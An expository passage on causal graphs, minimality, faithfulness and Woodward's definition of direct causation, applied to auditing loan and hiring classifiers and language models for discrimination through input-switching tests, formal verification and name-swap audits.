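- Every combination of values of the variables has a probability above zero (positivity).
- No two variables have a common cause that the graph omits.
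- The true graph satisfies the Markov condition and minimality.

Exactly one graph then fits the probabilities. The theorem doesn't assume faithfulness, so it still applies when influences cancel.

One can find the graph by taking the variables in order and finding each variable's parents among those before it. In *Bayesian Nets Are All There Is To Causal Dependence*, Spohn describes a variable's parents as the smallest set of earlier variables that screens it off from all the other earlier ones. He proposes this as a definition of direct causal dependence, while Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines leave causation undefined and treat the same statement as a consequence of their assumptions.

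In the bank's records with the 0.16 adjustment, A comes first and has no parents. X comes next, and A is its parent because the groups have different employment rates. Ŷ has four possible sets of parents. The empty set fails, because employment predicts approval. X alone fails, because the bank approves 70% of steady workers in one group and 86% in the other. A alone fails, because employment still predicts approval within each group. Ŷ must therefore have both A and X as parents. With the bank's original figures, X alone would have been enough, and there would have been no direct arrow from ethnic group to Ŷ.

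This theorem suits classifiers because a classifier computes its output from its inputs, so the output comes after them. Finding the parents of Ŷ doesn't require knowing the order of the other variables, as long as they all come before Ŷ. Two analysts could disagree about whether education affects employment or employment affects education and still agree on which arrows lead into the bank's decision.

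Sometimes outputs affect later inputs. If a refusal damages someone's credit record, for example, it can influence their next application. Spohn avoids such cycles by giving each variable a date. The credit record in January affects the decision in February, which affects the credit record in March, and no arrow runs backwards in time.

Time order does not help with hidden common causes. In the earlier graph that omits family wealth, minimality would keep an arrow from education to the loan decision even if the bank never looked at education.

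### Classifiers that leave nothing to chance

Any classifier without random elements violates positivity. If a bank approves everyone who has a steady job and nobody else, the combination of a steady job and a refusal has probability zero, so the theorem as stated doesn't apply.

However, when we look for the parents of the output, positivity matters only for the inputs. Peters (2014), in *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence*, studies the inference that relies on positivity: if B makes no difference to Ŷ once D is known, and D makes no difference once B is known, then B and D together make no difference to Ŷ. Peters shows that whether this inference is safe depends on which combinations of B, D and any other variables held fixed occur, and not on the values of Ŷ.

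We can prove the result directly for a deterministic classifier. We call an input *relevant* if changing it alone would change the output for at least one setting of the other inputs. We assume that every combination of inputs has nonzero probability.

The relevant inputs determine the output, so they screen off all the others. If two applicants have the same relevant inputs but differ in some irrelevant ones, we can turn the first applicant's data into the second's by changing one irrelevant input at a time. None of these changes affects the output, so both applicants get the same one.

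Every screening set must contain all the relevant inputs. If an input is relevant, some two combinations with nonzero probability differ only in that input and lead to different outputs. The variables in a set that omits the input have the same values in both combinations, so the set fails to screen off the input from the output. The smallest screening set is therefore unique. The same proof works if we add the protected attribute to the list of variables, whether or not the program receives it, as long as every combination still occurs.

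The minimal set of arrows may not be unique when some combinations of values never occur. Suppose one ethnic group lives only in the north of a town and the other only in the south, and a bank's program uses only the district to make its decision. District and ethnic group then each screen off the other from the decision. If we start with arrows from both to the decision, we can delete either arrow but must then keep the other. Peters and colleagues note that the order of deletion can affect the result when positivity fails.

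This can happen even when the two variables don't match perfectly. In an example from Peters, A lies either between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2, and B equals A plus an error of at most 0.3. In practice, a third variable depends only on whether B is positive or negative. Since A always has the same sign as B, the records fit two minimal graphs, one in which B affects the third variable and one in which A does.

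Ruling out such ties does not require full positivity. If one ethnic group lived in both districts and the other only in the north, three of the four combinations would occur. We could then compare people of the same group in different districts, and people of different groups in the same district. Peters proves that two variables cannot substitute for each other in this way if we can move between any two combinations that occur by changing one variable at a time, passing only through combinations that occur.

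### Faithfulness as a method and as a claim about causes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes faithfulness as a principle of method, not of metaphysics. Suppose A and Ŷ are independent and we know nothing about their order. The graph A → X ← Ŷ implies the independence. The graph with all three arrows allows it, but only if its parameters happen to balance. It seems reasonable to prefer the graph that explains the independence, without claiming that the other graph is impossible.

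Exact cancellation also looks like an unlikely accident. If the bank added 0.15 instead of 0.16, the second group's approval rate would be 61%, and the independence would disappear. In many standard kinds of model, the settings that produce exact cancellations have measure zero, which means roughly that a randomly chosen setting has no chance of producing one.

Lin and Zhang (2018), in *How to Tackle an Extremely Hard Learning Problem*, find this argument inadequate, because infinitely many other assumptions also fail only on a set of measure zero. They argue for Pearl-minimality instead. When two graphs can produce the same probabilities, any method of learning from records must get at least one of them wrong, so researchers must choose which one the method will fail to find. Lin and Zhang set demanding standards for a method, including that it find the truth in almost all cases and that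 its error rate stay low when the probabilities change slightly. They prove that any method that meets these standards can find the true graph only if that graph is Pearl-minimal. So a researcher who has only the records should proceed as if the true graph were Pearl-minimal, whether or not it is.

Lin and Zhang also repeat Zhang's earlier observation that Pearl-minimality is the part of faithfulness that researchers cannot test with data. If the true graph is Pearl-minimal but not faithful, no other graph can be faithful, because a faithful graph would imply all of the true graph's independences and more. With enough data, a researcher could discover that no graph is faithful and stop assuming faithfulness. In the 0.16 case, the data would give the researcher no reason to stop, because A → X ← Ŷ is faithful.

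Faithfulness is much harder to defend as a claim about how causes really work. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a gene that codes for a protein and also suppresses a second gene that codes for the same protein. The protein's presence may then not depend on the first gene. Lam cites Andersen's argument that systems that settle into an equilibrium over time tend to balance opposing effects in this way.

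Classifiers give an even clearer reason to doubt the measure-zero argument. A bank that wanted to equalise its approval rates would calculate the indirect effect and deliberately add exactly 0.16 to offset it. The argument rests on the assumption that nobody chose the numbers, so it is weakest where designers have tried to make outputs independent of a protected attribute.

Martinelli and colleagues argue that failures of faithfulness can be common even without such a purpose. Their example corresponds to a training scheme that also accepts anyone with a referral. Sex remains uncorrelated with acceptance no matter how many applicants have referrals. But the example depends on a coincidence, because exactly half the applicants must choose engineering. If 60% of each sex chose it, then among applicants without referrals the scheme would accept 60% of women and only 40% of men.

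Near-cancellations are probably a bigger practical problem than exact ones. Uhler and colleagues found in 2013 that they are frequent in finite samples, a result cited by Lam and also by Marx and colleagues. Suppose the bank adds 0.15, and an analyst has records for 1,000 applicants from each group. The true gap in approval rates is one percentage point, but the standard error of the estimate is about two points, so a statistical test will usually fail to detect the gap. An analyst who assumes faithfulness will then delete the arrow from ethnic group to approval. A test for minimality compares applicants with the same employment status, and among steady workers the gap is 15 points, about six times its standard error.

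Teh, Sadeghi and Soo (2024) conclude in *A General Framework on Conditions for Constraint-based Causal Learning* that Pearl-minimality is necessary for meaningful causal learning but too weak to replace faithfulness unless it is strengthened, for instance with background knowledge. The order of a classifier's inputs and output is knowledge of this kind. Teh and colleagues define Pearl-minimality relative to the class of graphs being considered. If we consider only graphs in which group comes first, employment second and the decision last, the bank's true graph is Pearl-minimal even with the 0.16 adjustment, because every smaller graph in that order violates the Markov condition.

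## When an arrow means direct causal influence

The Markov condition and minimality are both statements about probabilities. Reading an arrow as direct causal influence also requires a definition of direct influence and a proof that the arrows of a minimal graph match it. Two pairs of researchers have given such proofs, both using a definition from the philosopher James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003).

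### Woodward's definition

Woodward defines direct causes relative to a set of variables. B is a direct cause of C if and only if some possible intervention on B would change C, or the probabilities of its values, while other interventions hold every other variable in the set fixed.

When the bank adds 0.16 to the approval probability of everyone in group A=1, switching applicants' ethnic group leaves the approval rate at 62%, because the direct and indirect effects cancel. But if one intervention gives everyone a steady job and a second switches their group from A=0 to A=1, approval rises from 70% to 86%. Ethnic group is therefore a direct cause of approval. Woodward's *Causation and Manipulability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses a case of this kind to distinguish direct causes from *total causes*, which change the effect when the intermediate variables are free to vary.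 Ethnic group is not a total cause of approval here.

Whether a cause counts as direct depends on which variables the graph includes. With the bank's original figures, ethnic group is a direct cause of approval if the graph contains only those two variables, but an indirect cause once employment is added. Adding employment makes the description more detailed without changing what the bank does.

The definition also requires B to make a difference in at least one setting of the other variables, not all of them. Eberhardt's *Direct Cause* gives the example of a car with a dead battery, which won't start however much fuel it has. Fuel is still a direct cause of starting, because it makes a difference when the battery is charged. The test for minimality likewise requires a difference in at least one setting.

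Woodward places four conditions on an intervention. Suppose that, to find out whether steady employment affects a bank's decisions, a researcher uses a jobs programme to change who has steady employment.

- The programme must affect employment.
- It must override the usual causes of employment, so that participants' employment status depends on the programme alone.
- It must affect the bank's decision only through employment. A programme that also paid off participants' debts would fail this condition.
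- Taking part must be independent of anything that affects the decision by another route. The researcher cannot pick the applicants with the best credit histories.

These conditions mention causes, so Woodward has not reduced causation to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this circularity is harmless, because one can check the conditions without already knowing whether B causes C. For example, the researcher can find out whether the programme paid off any debts without knowing whether employment affects the bank's decision.

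Woodward also means "possible" in a generous sense. He accepts that the moon's gravity causes the tides, even though any physical process that moved the moon might disturb the tides in other ways too. It is enough that a well-founded theory lets us work out what would happen. Software meets this requirement easily, because the code determines an output for every combination of inputs, including combinations that no applicant has ever had. Nobody has a comparable theory of a jury. (Whether anyone could intervene on a person's race, as opposed to an entry on a form, is a separate dispute.)

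### From direct causes to minimality

Zhang and Spirtes (2011) show in *Intervention, determinism, and the causal minimality condition* that anyone who accepts Woodward's approach and the Markov condition must also accept minimality, if every combination of values has positive probability. Minimality then follows from what arrows mean, not from an extra preference for simple graphs.

The bank example shows why. Assume the arrows of the true graph represent exactly the direct causal relations in Woodward's sense, and the graph satisfies the Markov condition. Now suppose the graph isn't minimal, because it would still satisfy the condition without the arrow from ethnic group to approval. Then approval must be independent of ethnic group among people with the same employment status.

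Positivity ensures that both groups include people with and without steady jobs, so the records contain an approval rate for each of the four combinations. In both groups, the rate might be 70% for people with steady jobs and 30% for people without. An intervention doesn't change how each other variable depends on its parents, so setting employment and ethnic group from outside would produce the same rates. Switching the group would therefore not change the approval rate, with or without a steady job. By Woodward's definition, ethnic group is not a direct cause of approval, so the true graph could not have contained the arrow.

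The same reasoning works for any arrow in any DAG. It relies on positivity when it uses recorded rates in place of the results of interventions. If some combination of values never occurs, the records contain no rate for it, and intervening to produce it might reveal an influence that the records do not show.

### From minimality to direct causes

In *How Occam's Razor Provides a Neat Definition of Direct Causation*, Gebharter and Schurz (2014) start instead from the Markov condition and minimality. They prove that the arrows of the graph correspond exactly to Woodward's direct causes, provided that suitable interventions exist.

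To state this precisely, they add intervention variables to the graph, which work like switches. When a switch is off, its variable behaves as usual. When it is on, it forces the variable to take a particular value. For each variable C whose causes are in question, the proof needs the following premises:

- The graph has no cycles and includes every common cause of its variables.
- Every variable other than C has a switch that satisfies Woodward's conditions and can force it to take any of its values.
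- The switches leave the arrows between the original variables unchanged, and when all of them are off, the original probabilities hold.
- Each setting of the switches applies to some of the individuals in the population.
- The enlarged graph, with the switches included, satisfies the Markov condition and minimality.

Suppose first that the graph has an arrow from B to C. By minimality, B makes a difference to C for some values of C's other parents. If we use the switches to set those parents to these values and then change B with its own switch, the probabilities for C change, so B is a direct cause of C in Woodward's sense.

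Suppose that C changes when someone uses B's switch while the other switches hold everything else fixed. By the Markov condition, there must be an open path from B's switch to C. Nothing in the graph causes the switch, so the path starts with an arrow out of it. The path has no colliders, since these would block it, so all its arrows point forward. Woodward's third condition ensures that it passes through B. If there were another variable on the path between B and C, its switch would hold it fixed, blocking the path. So the path ends with an arrow directly from B to C.

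If the interventions exist, the Markov condition alone guarantees that every direct cause has an arrow. The converse, that every arrow represents a direct cause, requires minimality.

The premise about common causes is essential. In the earlier graph that omits family wealth, minimality keeps an arrow from education to the loan decision. But if someone set both education and income from outside, education would make no difference to the decision, so the arrow does not represent a direct cause.

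Gebharter and Schurz call their definition of direct causation partial because it applies only where the switches exist. They mention radioactive decay, which one can influence only by changing probabilities, and the philosopher Clark Glymour's view that nobody can manipulate sex or race in Woodward's sense. The premise is realistic for a program's inputs, since an auditor who can submit any combination of inputs has a switch for each one.

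### Interventions that only shift probabilities

Few interventions on people override all the usual causes of the variable they change. In Eberhardt's example, adding $5,000 to everyone's income doesn't change how much education and experience affect it. Interventions like this, which change a variable's probabilities without cutting it off from its usual causes, are called *soft*, while those that cut it off are called *surgical*.

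Soft interventions can miss a direct influence even when all the common causes are in the graph. In an invented example, a bank approves 30% of applicants without jobs, 50% of part-time workers and 70% of full-time workers. A government scheme helps some part-time workers into full-time jobs but causes just as many other part-time workers to lose their jobs, so the overall approval rate stays the same even though employment influences approval.

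| | No job | Part-time | Full-time | Approved overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scheme | 20% | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| After the scheme | 30% | 40% | 30% | 50% |

Employment has changed and the bank takes employment into account, yet the approval rate has stayed the same. (This requires at least three levels of employment. With only two, any shift between them would change the approval rate.)

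Gebharter and Schurz deal with such coincidences by adding a second soft intervention, on the output. Suppose the bank were persuaded to approve 55% of part-time workers and treat everyone else as before. The approval rate would then be 53% without the scheme and 52% with it, which shows that employment influences approval. Their theorem for soft interventions requires only these two interventions, one on the suspected cause and one on the effect. The analyst compares cases in which the effect's other parents already have the same values, and no longer has to force those values. If the enlarged graph satisfies the Markov condition and minimality, the arrows again match the direct causes.

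The weaker switch on the cause is enough only if the switch on the effect can change the bank's treatment of one kind of applicant without altering its treatment of any other. The analyst must also know the effect's other parents to compare cases that match on them. An outside researcher can rarely meet either requirement. Gebharter and Schurz say that they are only connecting a definition of causation with the arrows of a minimal graph, not proposing a method for discovering causes.

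### An influence that surgical interventions miss

Eberhardt describes a direct influence that no surgical intervention on the observed variables can detect, though a soft intervention can. His variables are abstract, but they fit a bank that records only whether applicants have steady jobs, whether they have savings, and whether it approved them. The bank doesn't record education, which affects employment and approval, or family wealth, which affects savings and approval. Having a job also makes people more likely to have savings.

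Eberhardt compares two models. In one, employment affects approval only through savings. In the other, it also has a direct effect, but only among educated applicants with savings. Without a steady job, these applicants have an 80% chance of approval. A steady job lowers the chance to 65% if the family is wealthy and raises it to 90% if it isn't. Since 40% of families are wealthy, the average with a steady job is

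0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.80.

The average is the same with or without a job. In this model, people with steady jobs are also equally likely to have savings whatever their family's wealth, so selecting savers does not change the average. The two models therefore give identical probabilities for the three recorded variables, both in ordinary records and in every experiment that sets one or two of them from outside.

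By Woodward's definition, employment is a direct cause of approval relative to all five variables, but not relative to the three recorded ones. Adding the other two variables reveals a direct influence that passes through neither of them, whereas adding variables often turns a direct cause into an indirect one.

A soft intervention on savings can show the direct influence. Suppose the intervention raises the chance of having savings from 80% to 85% for employed people from wealthy families and changes nothing else. People from wealthy families then make up slightly more than 40% of employed savers, so their overall average approval rate is no longer exactly 80% in the model with the direct influence. The probability that an applicant has a job, savings and an approved loan is 0.24856 in that model and 0.24928 in the model without the direct influence. The gap is tiny, but enough data would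 reveal it.

Eberhardt argues that this leaves Woodward with a dilemma. If only surgical interventions count, a researcher could demonstrate a direct influence that the definition excludes. If soft interventions on other variables count as well, the definition loses much of its practical appeal. A randomised trial works even if nobody knows what normally affects the treatment, but this soft intervention must target people from wealthy families, and wealth is not in the records. Other soft interventions on savings, such as changing how often unemployed people from wealthy families have savings, would not distinguish the models.

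It can also be unclear what counts as the same soft intervention in two models. In a model where employment directly influences approval, one can change the approval rate for a particular kind of employed applicant without changing it for otherwise identical unemployed applicants. In a model without that direct influence, both groups share one approval rate, so an intervention can't change it for only one of them.

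Eberhardt does not claim that Woodward's definition is inconsistent. His example depends on an exact balance, so one could exclude it by extending faithfulness to the results of experiments, although he thinks this would make the definition less appealing. The example is also compatible with Gebharter and Schurz's theorems, which require every common cause to be in the graph. It is mainly a reason for caution in studies of juries and loan officers, who may rely on unrecorded facts. An auditor with a complete list of a program's inputs can hold all of them fixed, so averaging cannot hide the influence of any one input.

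### Perfect proxies

Even if we have a complete list of a program's inputs, the records may not show which inputs matter. Suppose a bank's form records an applicant's sex as A, with A=1 for men. The bank's database uses A to fill in a title code Z, with Z=1 for "Mr", so Z always equals A. The bank's program approves an applicant only if A=1 and Z=1. The table compares this program with two others that each read only one of the fields.

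| A | Z | In the records? | Program that requires both | Program that reads only A | Program that reads only Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 0 | 0 | Yes | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 1 | 0 | Never | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 | Never | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |

When the program requires both A=1 and Z=1 for approval, A and Z are both direct causes of the output. Holding Z at 1 and switching A from 1 to 0 changes the output from approval to refusal, and so does holding A at 1 and switching Z from 1 to 0. The true graph therefore has arrows from A and Z to Ŷ, as well as the arrow from A to Z.

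This graph is not minimal, because we can delete either arrow into the output, but not both, without breaking the Markov condition. The same was true in the town where ethnic group matched district exactly. The records therefore fit two minimal graphs, A → Z → Ŷ and Z ← A → Ŷ, and each omits a real direct influence.

Zhang and Spirtes's first result doesn't apply because two of the four combinations of A and Z have probability zero. Gebharter and Schurz's theorem still works, because it assumes minimality only for the enlarged graph. In that graph, switches have given some applicants A=0 and Z=1, and others A=1 and Z=0, so all four combinations occur. Both arrows into Ŷ pass the test, and the enlarged graph is minimal. But an analyst with only the bank's records has no such applicants, and so cannot use the theorem to recover the missing arrow.

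If the program instead reads only Z, the true graph is A → Z → Ŷ, which is minimal, but the records still fit Z ← A → Ŷ equally well. The order of events does not help, because the bank has both fields before it makes its decision. An analyst could make only true assumptions and still conclude that the program reads an applicant's sex when it reads only the title code.

A few mismatches would restore positivity, but might not settle the question in practice. If the fields disagreed for one applicant in 1,000, 5,000 records would contain only about five informative cases, which could easily be too few if the bank's decisions also had a random element.

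### Whether minimality helps an auditor

Zhang and Spirtes accept that minimality can fail when positivity does, but they still defend the assumption on pragmatic grounds. They argue that when we judge a method for inferring causes, we should consider how people will use the inferred graph to reason about what would happen if things were different. So it matters which predictions would be wrong if an analyst used a minimal graph instead of the true one.

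Suppose half the bank's applicants are men and its program requires both fields to equal 1. The next table shows what the approval rate would be if one field were set for everyone, and the rate each minimal graph predicts.

| Intervention | True rate | Predicted by A → Z → Ŷ | Predicted by Z ← A → Ŷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(A=1) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| do(A=0) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| do(Z=1) | 50% | 100% | 50% |
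| do(Z=0) | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Both graphs correctly predict the effects of interventions on A, because the database then changes Z to match and no new combination arises. More generally, deleting a surplus arrow does not change the prediction if the intervention produces only combinations of parent values that already occur in the records. If the intervention produces new combinations, the full graph and the records together give no prediction, while the smaller graph gives one that may be wrong.

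This defence is reasonable for forecasting approval rates while the two fields continue to match, because the deleted arrow would not have improved any forecast that the records could support.

Minimal graphs are much less useful to an auditor who asks what the program would do with unusual inputs, because they can fail in those cases. Suppose a clerk enters "Mr" by mistake for a woman. The graph A → Z → Ŷ predicts that the program will approve her, but it will refuse her. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, hold that causal hypotheses ought to predict how the world will respond to an intervention, and by that standard the graph is a poor guide to this program. The two minimal graphs also disagree about whether the program uses sex directly, even though they agree about every intervention on A, and an auditor investigating direct discrimination would need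 to settle that question.

*On Learning Causal Structures from Non-Experimental Data without Any Faithfulness Assumption* (2018) applies to Pearl-minimality the argument that we should prefer graphs that explain independences. This argument has the same weakness. In the bank's records, approval is independent of sex given the title code. The graph A → Z → Ŷ explains this by leaving out any direct influence of sex on approval, but the real explanation is that the database copies one of the two fields, sex and title code, into the other.

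An auditor with only these records should therefore treat both arrows into Ŷ as possible and report that the records cannot show which of them are needed to represent the program. Anyone who can run the program can find out by submitting the two missing combinations.

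## Evidence from changing a classifier's inputs

Anyone who can run a program can submit the same application twice, changing one field, and compare the outputs. Such a test is seldom possible outside software, because no employer can interview the same applicant once as a man and once as a woman. In *Fairness Testing*, Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) pointed out that software makes this kind of causal experiment possible, and they built a tool called Themis that generates the tests automatically.

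The test applies Woodward's definition of a direct cause, with the program's inputs and output as the set of variables. Typing a value into a field is an intervention in his sense, so the graph must have an arrow from the field to Ŷ if at least one pair of applications that differ only in that field gets different outputs.

*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) gives a small example of a hiring program that uses an applicant's interview score from 1 to 5, sex, and years of experience from zero to five. The 60 possible applicants form 30 pairs that differ only in sex. Some pairs get the same decision, but the program accepts a woman with a score of 1 and three years of experience and rejects a man with the same record. This difference proves that the sex field influences the output.

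The comparison is valid only if nothing else changes between the two runs. Galhotra and colleagues therefore count everything that can affect a program as an input, including the user's actions and the program's environment. If the program uses random numbers, its outputs may differ by chance, so a tester has to use the same numbers in both runs or repeat each run many times.

Some fields cannot sensibly change alone. If a record lists a man as a husband, changing only his sex produces an impossible applicant, so the test in *Fairness Invariants* (2026) also changes "husband" to "wife". If the output changes, at least one of the two fields matters, but the test doesn't show which. Running the program on the impossible record could show which, provided the program accepts it.

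### Proving that an input has no influence

If a pair of outputs match, the field made no difference for that one combination of the other inputs. To prove that there is no arrow, a tester must cover every combination that could matter. A program with 20 yes-or-no inputs, one of them the protected attribute, has 2^19 = 524,288 combinations of the others, and each needs its own pair of runs. At 1,000 pairs a second this takes about nine minutes. With 40 such inputs it would take more than 17 years. (A tester who can see from the code that the program ignores some inputs can leave those out.)

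Themis tests a random sample instead. It estimates the share of inputs for which switching the attribute changes the output, and stops when the margin of error is small enough. The margin is

z × √(p(1 − p) / r),

where p is the share of changes so far, r is the number of tests, and z depends on the desired confidence (1.96 for 95%). Galhotra and colleagues tried it on 20 versions of programs that make financial decisions, 12 of which came from research on avoiding discrimination. Several of these techniques failed, in the worst case discriminating against 98% of one part of the input domain.

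Sampling easily finds common influences but is poor at ruling out rare ones. Suppose we test 10,000 random pairs out of the 524,288 and none shows a change. The formula then gives a margin of zero, because p is zero, but some untested pairs might still change. A standard calculation shows only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.03% of all pairs change, so there could still be roughly 150 that do. If exactly one pair changed, the sample would have a 2% chance of including it.

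Formal verification uses a proof instead of a sample of inputs. In *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) apply it to neural networks, which compute their output through layers of simple units called neurons. They write two copies of a network as one system of equations and inequalities. Both copies receive the same unprotected inputs but can receive different protected ones. A solver then searches for values that make the two outputs differ by more than a chosen tolerance. If it proves that no such values exist, the protected inputs have no influence above that tolerance anywhere in the input domain.

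Kim and colleagues save time by working with ranges of inputs. In their hiring example, the method first tries to prove that sex makes no difference for all 30 pairs at once, but fails. It then splits the applicants by interview score and certifies the 12 pairs with scores of 4 or 5, then the 6 with a score of 3. This covers 60% of the pairs without running the classifier on any of them individually. The remaining 12 include the woman and the man who got different decisions.

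Verification is still practical only for small networks. Kim and colleagues found that an earlier tool, Fairify, could certify only networks with up to 100 neurons, and the 20 networks that Akash and colleagues studied had between 10 and 318. Akash and colleagues' solver found discriminating pairs in 18 of the 20, and they treat the other two as certified, but their results show that Fairify found discriminating pairs in both. Either one tool gave a wrong result or the two were checking slightly different properties, so neither certificate is safe to rely on.

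According to *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025), a certificate requires an encoding that matches the program exactly and an exhaustive search. The main obstacle is that the number of paths through a network grows very rapidly with its size. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) instead starts with networks that Fairify can certify over the whole input domain before training begins.

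Another kind of proof starts from a causal graph instead of the program. In *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)*, Ceragioli and Primiero (2025) reason about statements such as "given that an applicant is 27 and married, the probability of a loan is 60%". Their *Weakening* rule lets one add a protected attribute, such as the applicant's sex, to the known facts without changing the probability, but only if those facts already d-separate the attribute from the output in the graph.

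With the proof system, an analyst doesn't have to check correlations for every value of every variable. But the graph is a premise of the proof, and Weakening can be used only if the graph already lacks the arrow in question. A solver that examines the program can provide evidence that the arrow is absent, and the proof system shows what would follow from its absence.

### When averages hide an influence

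An input can influence every output and still have an average effect of zero, as sex did in the earlier training scheme for engineers and nurses. The switching test can detect such influence. Suppose a grant programme accepts only northern women and southern men, and half the applicants of each sex live in each region.

| Region | Man | Woman | Effect of switching from man to woman |
|---|---|---|---|
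| North | Refuse | Accept | +1 |
| South | Accept | Refuse | −1 |

The mean effect is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, and the programme accepts half the women and half the men. Yet switching the sex field changes the decision for every applicant. Galhotra and colleagues define a group score, the difference between the groups' acceptance rates, which is zero here. They also define a causal score, the share of inputs for which the switch changes the output, which is 100%. To find out whether the arrow exists, a tester should therefore count changed outputs before averaging the effects.

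Two protected attributes can mask each other's influence in the same way. Ceragioli and Primiero describe training data on 680 people with two protected attributes, each of which has two values. For each value of either attribute, 79% of people have the favourable outcome. But the share is 90% for two of the four combinations of values and 75% for the other two. A program that learned this pattern would seem fair on each attribute separately, but switching one attribute while holding the other fixed would reveal the difference.

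### The field and the attribute it records

The switching test changes the race or sex entered on a form, not the person's actual race or sex. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use two variables for each characteristic, one for the person's true feature and one for the value that enters the program. The two normally match, but a tester can change the second without changing the first. The inputs cause the output regardless of how the true features affect one another, so a tester does not need to know whether, for example, education affects income.

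Janzing and colleagues use this distinction to correct the *Shapley value*, a popular measure of how much each input matters. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the expected output when that input is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time. For example, a program might output its first input and ignore its second. In the records the two inputs are always equal, and both are 1 for half the people. The person in this example has 1 for both inputs.

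Before we know either input, the expected output is 1/2. If we *observe* that the second input is 1, we can infer that the first is too, so the expected output rises by 1/2. If we already know the first input, learning the second doesn't change the expected output. The second input's score is the average of these two changes, 1/4, even though the program ignores that input. If we instead *set* the second input to 1 and let the first vary as usual, the expected output stays at 1/2, and the score is correctly zero. In the earlier bank example, where title always matched sex, the observational method would give sex a nonzero score even though the decision was based only on title.

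A program with no race field passes the switching test automatically, because there is nothing to switch. The bank described earlier whose software never used ethnic group would pass despite the 16-point gap in its approval rates, because the test cannot detect an influence that reaches the program through employment. In 2016 Amazon used software to decide which parts of the United States would get free same-day delivery. According to Galhotra and colleagues, the software did not consider race explicitly, but it excluded minority neighbourhoods because race correlated with other inputs.

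Even when the field exists, changing its value answers only one of two possible questions. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)*, ask whether a man who earns 65,000 a year would have had the same chance of a loan if he had been a woman. Changing the sex field and keeping the income shows how the program treats a woman who earns the same amount. But sex affects job opportunities, so if he had been a woman he would probably have had a different income. Working out that income requires a causal graph of society, which can't be obtained by running the program.

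### Audits that change a name

Many decision-makers are not told a person's race, so researchers vary a signal of it, usually a name. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) report the best-known experiment in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* They randomly assigned names to 4,870 fictitious résumés and sent them to employers who had advertised in Boston and Chicago newspapers. Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. Because of the random assignment, this gap of 3.2 percentage points is due to the names or to chance.

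The experiment measures an average across employers. Most advertisements received four different résumés, so nobody knows what a particular employer would have done with the same résumé under another name. Employers favoured the White-sounding names for 8.4% of the advertisements and the Black-sounding names for 3.5%, but differences between the résumés may explain some of these cases.

Bertrand and Mullainathan list other limits. They counted callbacks, not job offers or wages. Some employers may not have noticed the names, and many Black Americans do not have names this distinctive. The experiment establishes that the names influenced callbacks for these jobs, but critiques such as Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019) dispute whether that is an effect of race. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a résumé audit of language models, therefore treats its race and gender labels as shorthand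 for what a name signals.

Language models allow a closer comparison, since a researcher can submit the same résumé under two names. But auditors can test only a sample of prompts, because there are far too many to test them all and the models are far too large for the verification tools described above.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on 6,006 real job advertisements. Each model received 24,024 pairs of profiles, identical except that one had a Black-sounding name and the other a White-sounding name, and produced a yes-or-no callback decision for each profile. The table shows four models. A positive gap favours White-sounding names.

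| Model | Release | Gap in callback rate (points) | Pairs where only the White-sounding name got a callback | Pairs where only the Black-sounding name did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | 953 | 443 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | −1.04 | 543 | 792 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | 871 | 904 |

Nine of the 13 models released since 2024 favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias has reversed between generations of models. But the evidence for the earlier direction is weak, because GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from 2023. The audit also used a single prompt and one-word answers, and switched off step-by-step reasoning in models that have it.

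GPT-5.4-mini's changes in opposite directions nearly cancel out, much like the effects in the grant programme. Its average gap is almost zero, but changing the name changed its decision in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4% of the total. The model may not have responded to race in all those cases, since two White-sounding names might also have produced different decisions, and some changes may be random. Gao and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, but other researchers warn that this does not guarantee identical answers. Comparing two names from the same group, and submitting some résumés twice unchanged, would show how many of the 1,775 changes have nothing to do with race.

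That warning comes from Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, who found much less. They sent 40,726 requests to two models with downloadable weights (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3) and three without (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra). The models had to rate applicants, make yes-or-no decisions, or rank four candidates in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, the Black–White gap in callbacks was 0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero.

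Only one model, Qwen3.5-397B, was in both audits, and it favoured Black-sounding names by about a point in Gao and colleagues' test. Differences in design could explain why Vohra and Ravikiran found no gap. They averaged over five models, which can hide an effect in one of them. They also used only 12 basic résumés for hiring, while Gao and colleagues generated profiles for thousands of advertisements. A name is most likely to change a yes-or-no decision when the applicant is borderline, and 12 résumés may include few such applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran stress that their result does not rule out effects too small for the audit to detect.

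The format of the question may matter too. Lukk asked models to allocate charitable aid and found that they favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested for this reversal in hiring, lending and triage and did not find it. However, models ranked the first-listed candidate 0.11 positions higher on average, an effect at least comparable in size to any demographic difference in the rankings.

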